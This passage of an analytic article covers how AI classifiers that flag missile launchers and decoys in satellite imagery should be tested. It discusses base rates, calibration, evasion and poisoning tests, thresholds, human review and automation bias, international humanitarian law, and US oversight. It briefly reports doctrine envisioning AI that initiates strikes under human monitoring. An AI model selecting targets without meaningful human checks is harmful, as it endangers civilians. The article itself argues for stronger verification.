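| Decoy | 60 | 50% | 30 | 26% |
| Civilian truck | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 43% |

The detector raises no alert for 99.5% of the trucks, yet trucks cause 43% of its alerts and launchers cause only 31% (its precision). There are so many trucks that even a 0.5% error rate produces more alerts than the launchers do.

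If the district had only 20 launchers, the detector would flag 18 of them along with the same 30 decoys and 50 trucks. Precision would fall to 18%, and trucks would make up 51% of the alerts. If the opponent had also halved the number of decoys, precision would be slightly higher, at 22%, but trucks would make up 60%.

A test set with equal numbers of each object would hide the problem. With 1,000 of each, the same detector would flag 900 launchers, 500 decoys and 5 trucks. Its precision would be 64%, and trucks would account for fewer than one alert in 200. A manufacturer could truthfully quote that precision. The evaluator should therefore report the share flagged in each class, then multiply each share by the number of such objects expected where the detector will be used. Nobody knows exactly how many launchers an opponent has, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible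 numbers.

Even the 0.5% error rate for trucks may be an average over very different vehicles. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 trucks are crane lorries, and the detector flags 40 of those and 10 of the other 9,900 as launchers. The error rate is then 40% for crane lorries and about 0.1% for the other trucks. A reviewer who knew this would check any reported launcher near a building site much more carefully.

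### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the detector flags civilian trucks at a true rate *p*, and the evaluator shows it *n* trucks. If the trials are independent, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

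With no errors, 300 trials therefore support the claim "below 1%", and 3,000 support "below 0.1%". A single error raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so 3,000 trials with one false alert support only "below 0.16%".

In the district with 10,000 trucks, the detector could flag only three or four trucks, or about 0.035%, if trucks were to make up 5% of the alerts and the launcher and decoy alerts stayed the same. Demonstrating that rate would take about 8,600 trials on trucks without a false alert. Even an error rate just under 0.1% could produce about ten false truck alerts in each search, and a satellite may search the district every day.

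It is hard to find enough examples of rare targets to test a detector well. Even if a detector finds a new launcher in all 30 existing images of it, the detector could still miss up to about 10% of such launchers.

The trials also have to be independent. Testing on 3,000 video frames of ten trucks is closer to running ten trials than 3,000, because a detector that accepts a truck in one frame will probably accept it in the next. Results from 3,000 trucks photographed in summer also don't show how the detector will perform in snow.

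Repeated testing on the same images also weakens the claim. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a model on the same 300 trucks, and each version has a true error rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of making no errors. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 20 would make no errors is about 63%. The developers could then pick that version and report "no errors in 300 trials". Withholding the independent test set from the developers prevents this, as long as the testers don't give them detailed results after every attempt.

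### Checking the scores

To check calibration, the evaluator sorts the detections into groups by confidence score and compares each group's average score with the share that were right. Suppose 100 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 70 of them are right, while another 100 average 0.65 and 55 are right. The gaps are 25 and 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of detections, which here is 17.5 points. That average does not show that the high scores, which people are most inclined to trust, are the least reliable. The evaluator should therefore report the gap for each group, separately for each region and sensor.

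Developers can often reduce the gap without retraining. A common method divides all the raw scores by the same constant before softmax turns them into shares. In the earlier example, raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 gave "launcher" a confidence of 0.84. Dividing the scores by 2 first lowers that to 0.63. Developers choose the constant that best fits a set of images kept out of training. This makes the detector less overconfident, but it doesn't correct wrong labels because the highest score stays the highest.

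Calibration also depends on prevalence. A well-calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one that the object is a launcher. In a district with half as many launchers and the same number of everything else, the odds fall to 4.5 to one, or 82%. With a tenth as many launchers, they fall to 0.9 to one, or 47%. The object looks the same in the image, so the detector still gives it 0.9. Someone has to correct the score outside the model, using an estimate of how many launchers are in the district.

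### Deception and updates

The tests described so far assume an opponent who does not adapt to the detector. The Department of Defense manual requires live-fire testing, which examines how systems survive and perform under attack, to include evasion (deceiving the finished model) and data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from). It also requires testers to try to extract information from the system by querying it.

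In a useful deception test, a separate team makes the decoys and coverings and can revise them after the first results, as an opponent would. The test also needs plain coverings of the same size to serve as controls. The results should show separately how many decoys the detector accepted as targets and how many real targets it missed.

The evaluator has to repeat the tests after every update, and comparing totals isn't enough. The old and new versions may each flag 50 of the 10,000 trucks, but 35 of the new version's 50 may be trucks the old one didn't flag. Analysts who had learned to distrust alerts near the timber yard would then face different mistakes. The evaluator can find these changes by running both versions on the same images and listing the objects they classify differently.

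Pierson complains that the approval process freezes a model, so it goes out of date while opponents adapt. She wants officials to approve retraining and performance monitoring together with the model. This is reasonable if retesting is quick, and much of it can be, because a computer can run the new version on thousands of stored images overnight. But stored images can't be used to test how the new version handles a decoy that first appeared last week. The manual calls for as much automation as possible, a growing independent test set, early detection of changes in the incoming data, and a way to go back to an earlier version if the new one performs badly.

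### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose *p* is the chance that an object is a real launcher, *C*<sub>FP</sub> is the cost of a wrong alert and *C*<sub>FN</sub> is the cost of a miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, because the alert is wrong with probability 1 − *p*. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. An alert is the cheaper choice when

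$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > p^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a wrong alert is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 99 ÷ (99 + 1), or 99%. If a wrong alert only takes up a minute of an analyst's time and a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%.

The formula needs a probability, and a detector's score is not necessarily one. If the scores are uncalibrated, a threshold that looks very cautious can do more harm than having no detector. Suppose a commander counts each false alert as 99 units of harm and each missed launcher as 1, and so sets the threshold at 0.99. Suppose also that only 70% of the objects that score above it are launchers. Out of 100 alerts, 30 are false, for a total of 2,970 units of harm. Raising none of those alerts would have missed 70 launchers, for a total of 70 units.

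A single penalty for all wrong alerts also fails to distinguish decoys from civilian trucks. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an alert on a decoy, 1 for missing a launcher and 20 for an alert on a civilian truck. If an object has a 90% chance of being a launcher, a 9% chance of being a decoy and a 1% chance of being a civilian truck, the expected penalty is 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.29 for an alert and 0.90 for no alert, so the detector should raise one. If the chances for another object are 90%, 1% and 9%, the expected penalty for an alert is 0.01 + 1.80 = 1.81, so the detector should not raise one, although both objects are equally likely to be launchers.

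This arithmetic can help set the threshold for showing an object to an analyst, but it can't justify an attack. If someone judged leaving a launcher intact to be nine times as bad as killing a family in a truck, the formula would give a threshold of 10%, and objects that were probably civilian would qualify for a strike. The law of armed conflict doesn't allow that trade-off, because a civilian truck isn't a lawful target, however much harm a missed launcher might do. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* cites Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to take all feasible precautions. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but customary law imposes a corresponding duty.

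Weighing civilian harm against military advantage can't make a civilian truck a lawful target. That comparison is a test of whether an attack on a lawful target is proportionate, given the incidental harm it is expected to cause civilians.

Any threshold below certainty accepts some wrong alerts, and so implicitly gives them a weight. But the legal duty concerns what people do about the remaining doubt, and they must still make a further check if one is feasible, even when a strike has the lower expected loss. An evaluator can first set a limit on civilian false alerts and then use expected loss only to choose among thresholds that meet it, though meeting the limit doesn't authorise a strike.

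*Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that states should have to show, in a way others can verify, that their use of AI targeting tools complies with the law. Error rates for each class, measured on withheld images, would be useful evidence.

### Letting the model return "unknown"

Besides raising an alert or dismissing an object, a detector can return "unknown" and pass the object to a person, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining is the best choice when a review carries a smaller loss than the expected loss from either alerting or dismissing. If a wrong alert carries a loss of 99 units, a miss 1 and a review 0.5, the detector should dismiss objects with less than a 50% chance of being launchers, raise an alert above about 99.5%, and return "unknown" in between. If a review carried a loss of more than 0.99 units, abstaining would never be worthwhile.

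Suppose the detector in the district search returns "unknown" for 68 of its 116 alerts: 8 launchers, 20 decoys and 40 trucks. The remaining 48 alerts are 28 launchers, 10 decoys and 10 trucks. Precision rises from 31% to 58%, and the share of trucks among the alerts falls from 43% to 21%. But if nobody has time to review the 68 unknowns, recall falls from 90% to 70%. If tired reviewers approve them all, the result is the same 116 alerts as before.

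The evaluator should therefore report the number of unknowns next to the precision, because a developer could otherwise get excellent precision by making the model abstain on everything difficult.

Abstention also works only when the model gives low scores to objects it is likely to misclassify, and a good decoy may score 0.99 as a target. The test therefore has to count how many decoys and unfamiliar objects the model labeled "unknown". A weapon that selects its own target has to break off the attack when the model returns "unknown", and the evaluator needs to test that too.

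### What the rules require, and who enforces them

US rules cover much of this procedure. The Department of Defense manual requires withheld data, deception tests and plans for testing after updates, but it sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of trials, and its procedures don't require a calibration check. It also excludes generative AI, including the newer models that describe an image in sentences, until testing methods mature. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become difficult for many AI components.

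The office responsible for the manual, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has since lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he called some of its functions redundant and that the department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

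GAO, the congressional watchdog, reports in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 100 civilian posts, more than the office had in GAO's table. It also quotes GAO's finding that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of oversight, with some officers covering types of warfare in which they lack expertise. None of this shows that a particular classifier went untested, but a manual that leaves so much to the tester's judgement works less well with fewer expert testers.

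A separate Department of Defense rule, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. According to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*, senior officials must review non-exempt autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, in addition to the testing all weapons need. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive has no specific testing protocols for newer AI.

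On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That definition could bring classifiers like Maven's under the directive.

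A GAO survey published on 14 October 2026 examined how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets, follow the department's guidelines. Officials on six had found risks in operational use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said that their project's requirements didn't align with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so a few of these gaps may close. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying because models tend to lose accuracy over time.

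Congress may make some of the requirements binding. Senators Coons and Reed have proposed the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would set rules for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and AI. A Senate panel has approved a framework that would write the existing weapons review into law and specify testing criteria, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, which would make it much easier to trace a wrong label.

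Another Senate provision would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational testing, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Pentagon's own plan for such a command emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Testers within the command would be close to the users and may find practical faults sooner, but they would work for the organisation that wants the system in service.

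Other official schemes are more general. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for systems to have well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. In 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, and the NGA announced a pilot scheme to accredit models for satellite imagery. Pierson writes that when a model is used for targeting, its output needs validation across sensors, conditions and time. Accreditation could help a commander who has no way to test a model, but only if the certificate lists the regions and sensors the tests covered and the error rates they found.

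### Recognising protected emblems

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and intentionally attacking them is a war crime. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* (April 2026) argues that US tests do not check whether targeting algorithms recognise these emblems. It also finds no specific requirement that the algorithms recognise aid workers, and no clear standard for measuring whether they do.

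Aid convoys can resemble military ones. Aid workers often travel in organised columns and armoured vehicles, use guarded compounds, communicate a lot and stay in contact with armed groups to avoid attack. If every convoy in a training set is military, a model may well learn to treat any convoy as a target.

The Just Security article correctly says that the Defense Department's testing manual contains no instruction to test emblem recognition. Outsiders can't inspect the training data, so the article's cautiously worded claim that emblems are missing from it is an inference.

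The article proposes a pass/fail test that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present. It also proposes that commanders confirm, before deployment, that someone has validated the system for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area. The second proposal is probably more valuable because it would also catch errors involving civilians who display no emblem.

Emblem recognition depends on the sensor. A red cross 1 m wide on an ambulance roof is about three pixels wide in a 30 cm satellite image, and ordinary paint barely shows up on radar. A model that passes the test on drone video could therefore miss the same emblem in satellite images. Nobody should treat a missing emblem as evidence that a building is military, since most homes and schools have none, so the test set also needs protected sites without visible markings.

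An opponent might also paint a red cross on a launcher, although the law forbids it. Just Security argues that an enemy's crime doesn't remove the duty to protect civilians. But if the software deleted every alert that included an emblem, it would reward the deception. Sending such objects to a person, with the emblem clearly marked and no strike recommended, would satisfy the proposed test without making launchers easy to hide.

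Passing a test also means little if the test has too few trials. Zero errors on ten marked vehicles would still be consistent with a failure rate of about 26%. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" would take 300 independent trials without an error, and those trials would need to include faded paint, snow-covered roofs and the logos of aid groups that work in the area.

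## Checks between an alert and a strike

Even a well-tested detector raises false alerts, and whether one kills anyone depends on what people do next. In an attack planned days ahead, an alert passes through about eight checks, which catch different errors. When the target may drive off within minutes, most of these checks are shortened or skipped.

The most recent public US doctrine on choosing and approving targets is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon updated it in September 2024 and April 2026 but has released neither version, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV. Some details in the 2018 version may therefore be out of date.

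### An alert in deliberate targeting

Deliberate targeting means attacking a known target on a planned schedule. Suppose the detector has labelled a netted shape beside a village "launcher".

An analyst opens the image and compares it with the label. This catches obvious mistakes, such as a haystack, wreck or patterned tarpaulin labeled as a target, but not a decoy that looks real from above. Neither this check nor any later one can find a launcher that raised no alert, because the checks only cover alerts.

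The analyst then looks for corroborating evidence from another source, such as a radar image, intercepted radio traffic or a night of drone video. If the video shows the suspected launcher carrying produce to market, the analyst can rule it out as a target. Corroboration fails when the sources aren't independent, for instance when a radar analyst reports a launcher partly because the map already shows one there.

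The next check is target vetting, in which intelligence agencies review whether the file describes the target's function correctly, for example whether a barracks has become a clinic. Vetting is optional under the 2018 doctrine. The commander requests it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, and may attack whatever the agencies conclude. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take time away from the riskiest ones. That is reasonable, but it means vetting depends on somebody already doubting the label, and nobody has a reason to doubt a wrong label that looks certain. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Yet it is unclear whether commanders used it before the strike on the school in Minab, according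 to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Staff also compare the location with the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and embassies. Software can do this in moments for every target. But the list can't protect a school that nobody has entered on it, or a civilian truck, which has no fixed location. A building missing from the list isn't automatically a lawful target. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany pointed out that some places are listed for policy reasons, so attacking them isn't always unlawful.

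The estimate of civilian harm, which US forces call a collateral damage estimate, covers the people and buildings around the target. It can show that a launcher is too close to a block of flats for the planned weapon, but it depends on the target being identified correctly. If the supposed launcher is actually a family's truck on an empty road, the estimate omits the family and may be zero. Under the 2018 doctrine, a strike decision can't rest on the number alone, and cases expected to exceed set limits go to the defense secretary or the president.

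A military lawyer reads the file and advises on whether the attack would be lawful. The lawyer can object to striking a protected site or ask why the case rests entirely on one image, but usually cannot independently check what is under a camouflage net. A board then validates the target, which means confirming that it fits the commander's aims, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The commander can refuse the target or ask for another day of surveillance. Either can stop an attack based on weak evidence, provided the summary the commander receives still shows that the evidence is weak. The commander also faces some pressure to approve. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that removing one seemingly isolated target can make an entire list ineffective.

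A crew or drone operator checks the scene one last time just before releasing the weapon. This check can reveal that the vehicle has left or that a bus has parked beside it, but it can't show who is inside a building, and a good decoy looks the same as it did in the target file. A missile that flies 800 km at 800 km/h arrives an hour after the last check unless someone can watch the target and redirect the missile. Allies also differ on when they need a fresh identification. Under Italy's reservation to the NATO doctrine, positive identification during the mission is always necessary only for targets that come up at short notice.

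Of these eight checks, only analyst review, corroboration, vetting and the last look re-examine what the object is. The no-strike list concerns its location. The harm estimate, the legal review and the commander's approval mostly rely on the earlier identification, so a target can pass several checks without anyone questioning its label again.

### When there are only minutes, or no link

Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear or move during an operation. US doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff identify the object during the fix step. If they can't identify it, they are supposed to keep looking, much as a detector that returns "unknown" passes the object to a person.

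Mobile missile launchers are the doctrine's example of an urgent target that is "known but not located". Commanders decide in advance that such launchers are worth attacking at once, and their staff prepare for it. So when a shape appears under a net in an image, commanders have already approved launchers as a type of target. The only remaining question is whether the shape is a launcher, which is the judgement the classifier has just made.

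When time is short, corroboration depends on which sensors are nearby. Agencies rarely have time to vet the target, and staff have to shorten the harm estimate and the legal advice. They can still check the no-strike list, because comparing coordinates takes very little time.

Jamming in Ukraine has led both sides to use drones that can stay on a target without an operator. The operator picks a vehicle on the video, the software locks onto it, and the drone keeps flying toward it if the radio link fails, so the operator's choice may be the last check. A drone that locks on at 500 m and flies at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to arrive. Without the link, nobody can call it off in that time if a child climbs out of the vehicle or the software switches to the car behind. The lock may also prevent some harm, since a drone without one could come down anywhere when it loses its link.

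### What a second check is worth

In the search described earlier, the detector raised 116 alerts, of which 36 were launchers, 30 were decoys and 50 were civilian trucks. Suppose one reviewer has independent evidence and passes 90% of the launchers, 50% of the decoys and 5% of the trucks. Suppose a second reviewer sees only the image that the detector saw and passes 90% of the launchers, 90% of the decoys and 60% of the trucks.

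| Alerts remaining | Launchers | Decoys | Trucks | Precision | Trucks among alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 36 | 30 | 50 | 31% | 43% |
| After the independent check | 32.4 | 15 | 2.5 | 65% | 5% |
| After a review of the same image | 32.4 | 27 | 30 | 36% | 34% |

The independent check removes nearly all the trucks, while a review of the same image leaves 30 of them. Reviewing the same image also doesn't help separate decoys from launchers, because the reviewer passes both at the same rate. The detector missed 4 real launchers, and each reviewer dismisses another 3 or 4, so recall falls from 90% to 81%.

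The file may not show whether the reviewer had separate evidence. An approver who wrongly assumes the reviewer did would put the chance of a real launcher at 65% when it is 36%.

Professional radiologists made a similar mistake in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). They gave an AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information. On average, seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance, but getting contextual information did. Military analysts may behave differently, and radiologists don't have to deal with decoys. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer may gain more from knowing what a yard is normally used for than from seeing the classifier's score again.

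### How people use a machine's advice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a system's advice despite good reason to follow it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The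 advice was right or wrong at random. It came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

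Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Participants were right in only 53% of practice rounds, against 50% expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. So the curve is better evidence of who follows AI advice in general than of who follows it when it is wrong.

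A newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguishes right AI advice from wrong. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only the rounds with wrong AI advice are counted, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

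The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. This is a reason to show reviewers a detector's error rates for the region they are working on.

Both groups reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. The total number of rounds is about what the researchers would get by counting every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the person's first answer was already right and needed no change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in their own judgement.

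The cadets volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a little course credit, and no lives were at stake. They took it in 2025, three years after the survey of the public. More importantly for targeting, the design couldn't measure omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a detector misses a launcher.

Experience does not seem to protect reliably against automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes research in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, but also a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than novices. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct alerts in a row may therefore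 be poorly prepared to catch an error in the next one.

Serious accidents have happened both when crews relied on a faulty automated system and when they rejected a correct identification. Horowitz and Kahn write that failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people in 2003, and that the habit of leaving the system on its automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

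An armed force can test its reviewers by adding images of known trucks and decoys to their queue without telling them which images are tests. The share of these images they approve is the pass rate used in the calculation above.

### A target every 86 seconds

US forces reportedly struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes for each target. The Pentagon has claimed 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes, which would give ten teams about 42 minutes for each.

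These figures describe the pace of the attack but give little indication of how long anyone spent on a target. Planners may have reviewed fixed sites such as radar stations and missile bases months or years earlier. The number of teams is also invented. It is unclear whether the 1,000 refers to targets struck, as RUSI writes, or to the roughly 1,000 targets that The Decoder says the Claude model inside Maven suggested on the first day. According to RUSI, the degree of human oversight in Iran is still unclear.

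The drawback of reviewing a target early is that the file goes out of date. For a radar station on a hill, a quick comparison with a new image may be enough. For a building that could have changed hands, somebody has to repeat the review, and for a mobile launcher, last month's position is useless.

Lavender searches databases of suspected fighters and proposes people as targets. Early reports claimed that its Israeli operators had only seconds to judge each person. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably incorrect and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the main decision was how much confidence to require, and raising that threshold would have changed more than giving each operator another ten minutes.

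Software could improve verification. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that it could compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. No staff could do this by hand every morning, and the comparison would add new evidence, which a second look at the same image would not. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets, ten teams with 240 hours of work between them in a day could spend five minutes on each of the other 950 and still have over three hours for each of the 50. The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley made a broader version of this case when announcing new AI tools for targeting in June 2026, promising commanders faster access to better information with human judgement at the centre.

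The benefit depends on how the command uses the time saved. If it uses the time to strike more targets, the teams are back to 14 minutes, and the software has now marked most targets as needing no attention. A clinic missing from the public map would be among the 950. In the fictional attack that Airwars describes, the procedure requires a review and the evidence is available, but the analyst has only three minutes to decide, too little for a proper review. The analyst skips part of the evidence and confirms the software's rating.

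A command that wants the benefit without this risk could set a minimum review time for each class of target and let the number of strikes vary. It could also record how often reviewers reject a target, since 1,000 approvals in a row would mean either that the detector is extremely accurate or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

### What the law requires before an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I bears directly on a machine's label. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and is neither civilian nor specially protected. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong.

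Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is making that contribution must presume that it isn't. Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one.

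The presumption in Article 52 clearly covers a house. It less clearly covers an unidentified shape under a net, because nobody knows what the shape is normally used for. The duty to verify applies in both cases. If someone is sitting in the cab, the rule about people applies too.

States commonly understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Waiting two hours for a radar satellite may be feasible when the target is a depot but not when it is a launcher about to fire. Once software can compare a target with a current map in a second, a commander will find it hard to argue that the comparison wasn't feasible.

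The United States isn't a party to the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The revised manual requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position much closer to the protocol, although the manual doesn't specify how strong the information must be.

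Lawyers disagree about how certain an attacker must be before a strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 1987 commentary on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, wants attackers to seek more information even if the doubt is slight. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it doesn't override a commander's duty to protect his troops. In the Galić case of 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, with the information available, to believe that the person was a combatant. Some lawyers would let the required certainty vary with the danger and the time available. Others want a fixed minimum because they think urgency would otherwise excuse guesswork.

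None of these positions has an agreed percentage. But after the same-image review above, an alert has only a 36% chance of being a launcher and a 34% chance of being a civilian truck, and probably none of them would permit an attack on that evidence alone. After the independent check, the chance of a launcher is 65%, and most of the remainder is decoys. A lawyer would still ask whether another look could rule out the 5% that are trucks.

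### US policy on human judgement and civilian harm

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, DoDD 3000.09 of January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Just Security explains that the directive distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, rather than using the common terms "in the loop" (a person starts each action) and "on the loop" (a person monitors the system and can stop it). A drone that flies itself to the vehicle its operator chose generally counts as semi-autonomous, so it may not need the senior review required for autonomous weapons.

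Weapons under the directive must also work against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, which presumably include decoys. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off the attack or get input from the operator, which a drone without a link can't do. The Department of Defense also requires anyone who authorises or operates such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

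The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. The 90 days allowed for the update ended on 3 September, but public confirmation of a finished text is hard to find.

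According to NDTV, the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 has a new chapter on the future that envisions a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. Both accounts could be accurate, since the official was describing the present. But under the proposed arrangement, a reviewer could no longer prevent a strike by doing nothing, so every omission error would become more dangerous.

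Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". NOTUS points out that the bill doesn't describe what that judgement would look like. Someone who approves a target after looking for ten seconds at the same image the classifier analysed might meet the requirement. A requirement for independent evidence or a minimum review time would be easier to enforce.

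A Pentagon action plan of 2022 and an instruction of December 2023 created a centre for civilian protection and specialist posts in the commands. The plan also addressed misidentified targets, including planners' tendency to notice only evidence that confirms a label. In 2025 the department under Hegseth began to dismantle this work, and RUSI writes of the "gutting" of the authorities responsible for it. The April 2026 doctrine nevertheless contains new material on civilian harm, which a Joint Staff spokesperson called a key update. This material will be of little help in catching wrong labels if the commands no longer have the staff to apply it.

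## What strikes on decoys cost

If a decoy gets through all these checks, the attacker wastes a weapon and a flight on it. The launcher it was protecting survives and can still fire. Unless somebody notices the mistake, the attacker also records the decoy as a destroyed launcher.

That false entry can do more harm than the wasted weapon. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers and 100 decoys, and the attacker destroys 80 objects, half of them decoys. The enemy still has 60 launchers, but the attacker's records show only 20 left. A commander who relies on those records to send ships through a strait will face three times as many launchers as expected.

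### A $3 million missile and a cheap fake

NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* puts the average cost of an Israeli missile at around $3 million and that of a decoy at "a few dollars". At $3 a decoy, the missile costs a million times as much. A few dollars might cover a silhouette made with leftover paint, but a convincing launcher costs far more. In 2023 the Czech company Inflatech put the cost of its inflatable decoys at $10,000 to $100,000, so a $3 million missile would cost 30 to 300 times as much as the decoy.

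Even these ratios assume that the attacker fires a missile at every decoy. If an army sets out ten of the $100,000 models and the attacker hits one, the army has spent $1 million to waste a $3 million missile, though it can reuse the other nine decoys. If the attacker drops a $30,000 guided bomb instead, the decoy costs more than the weapon.

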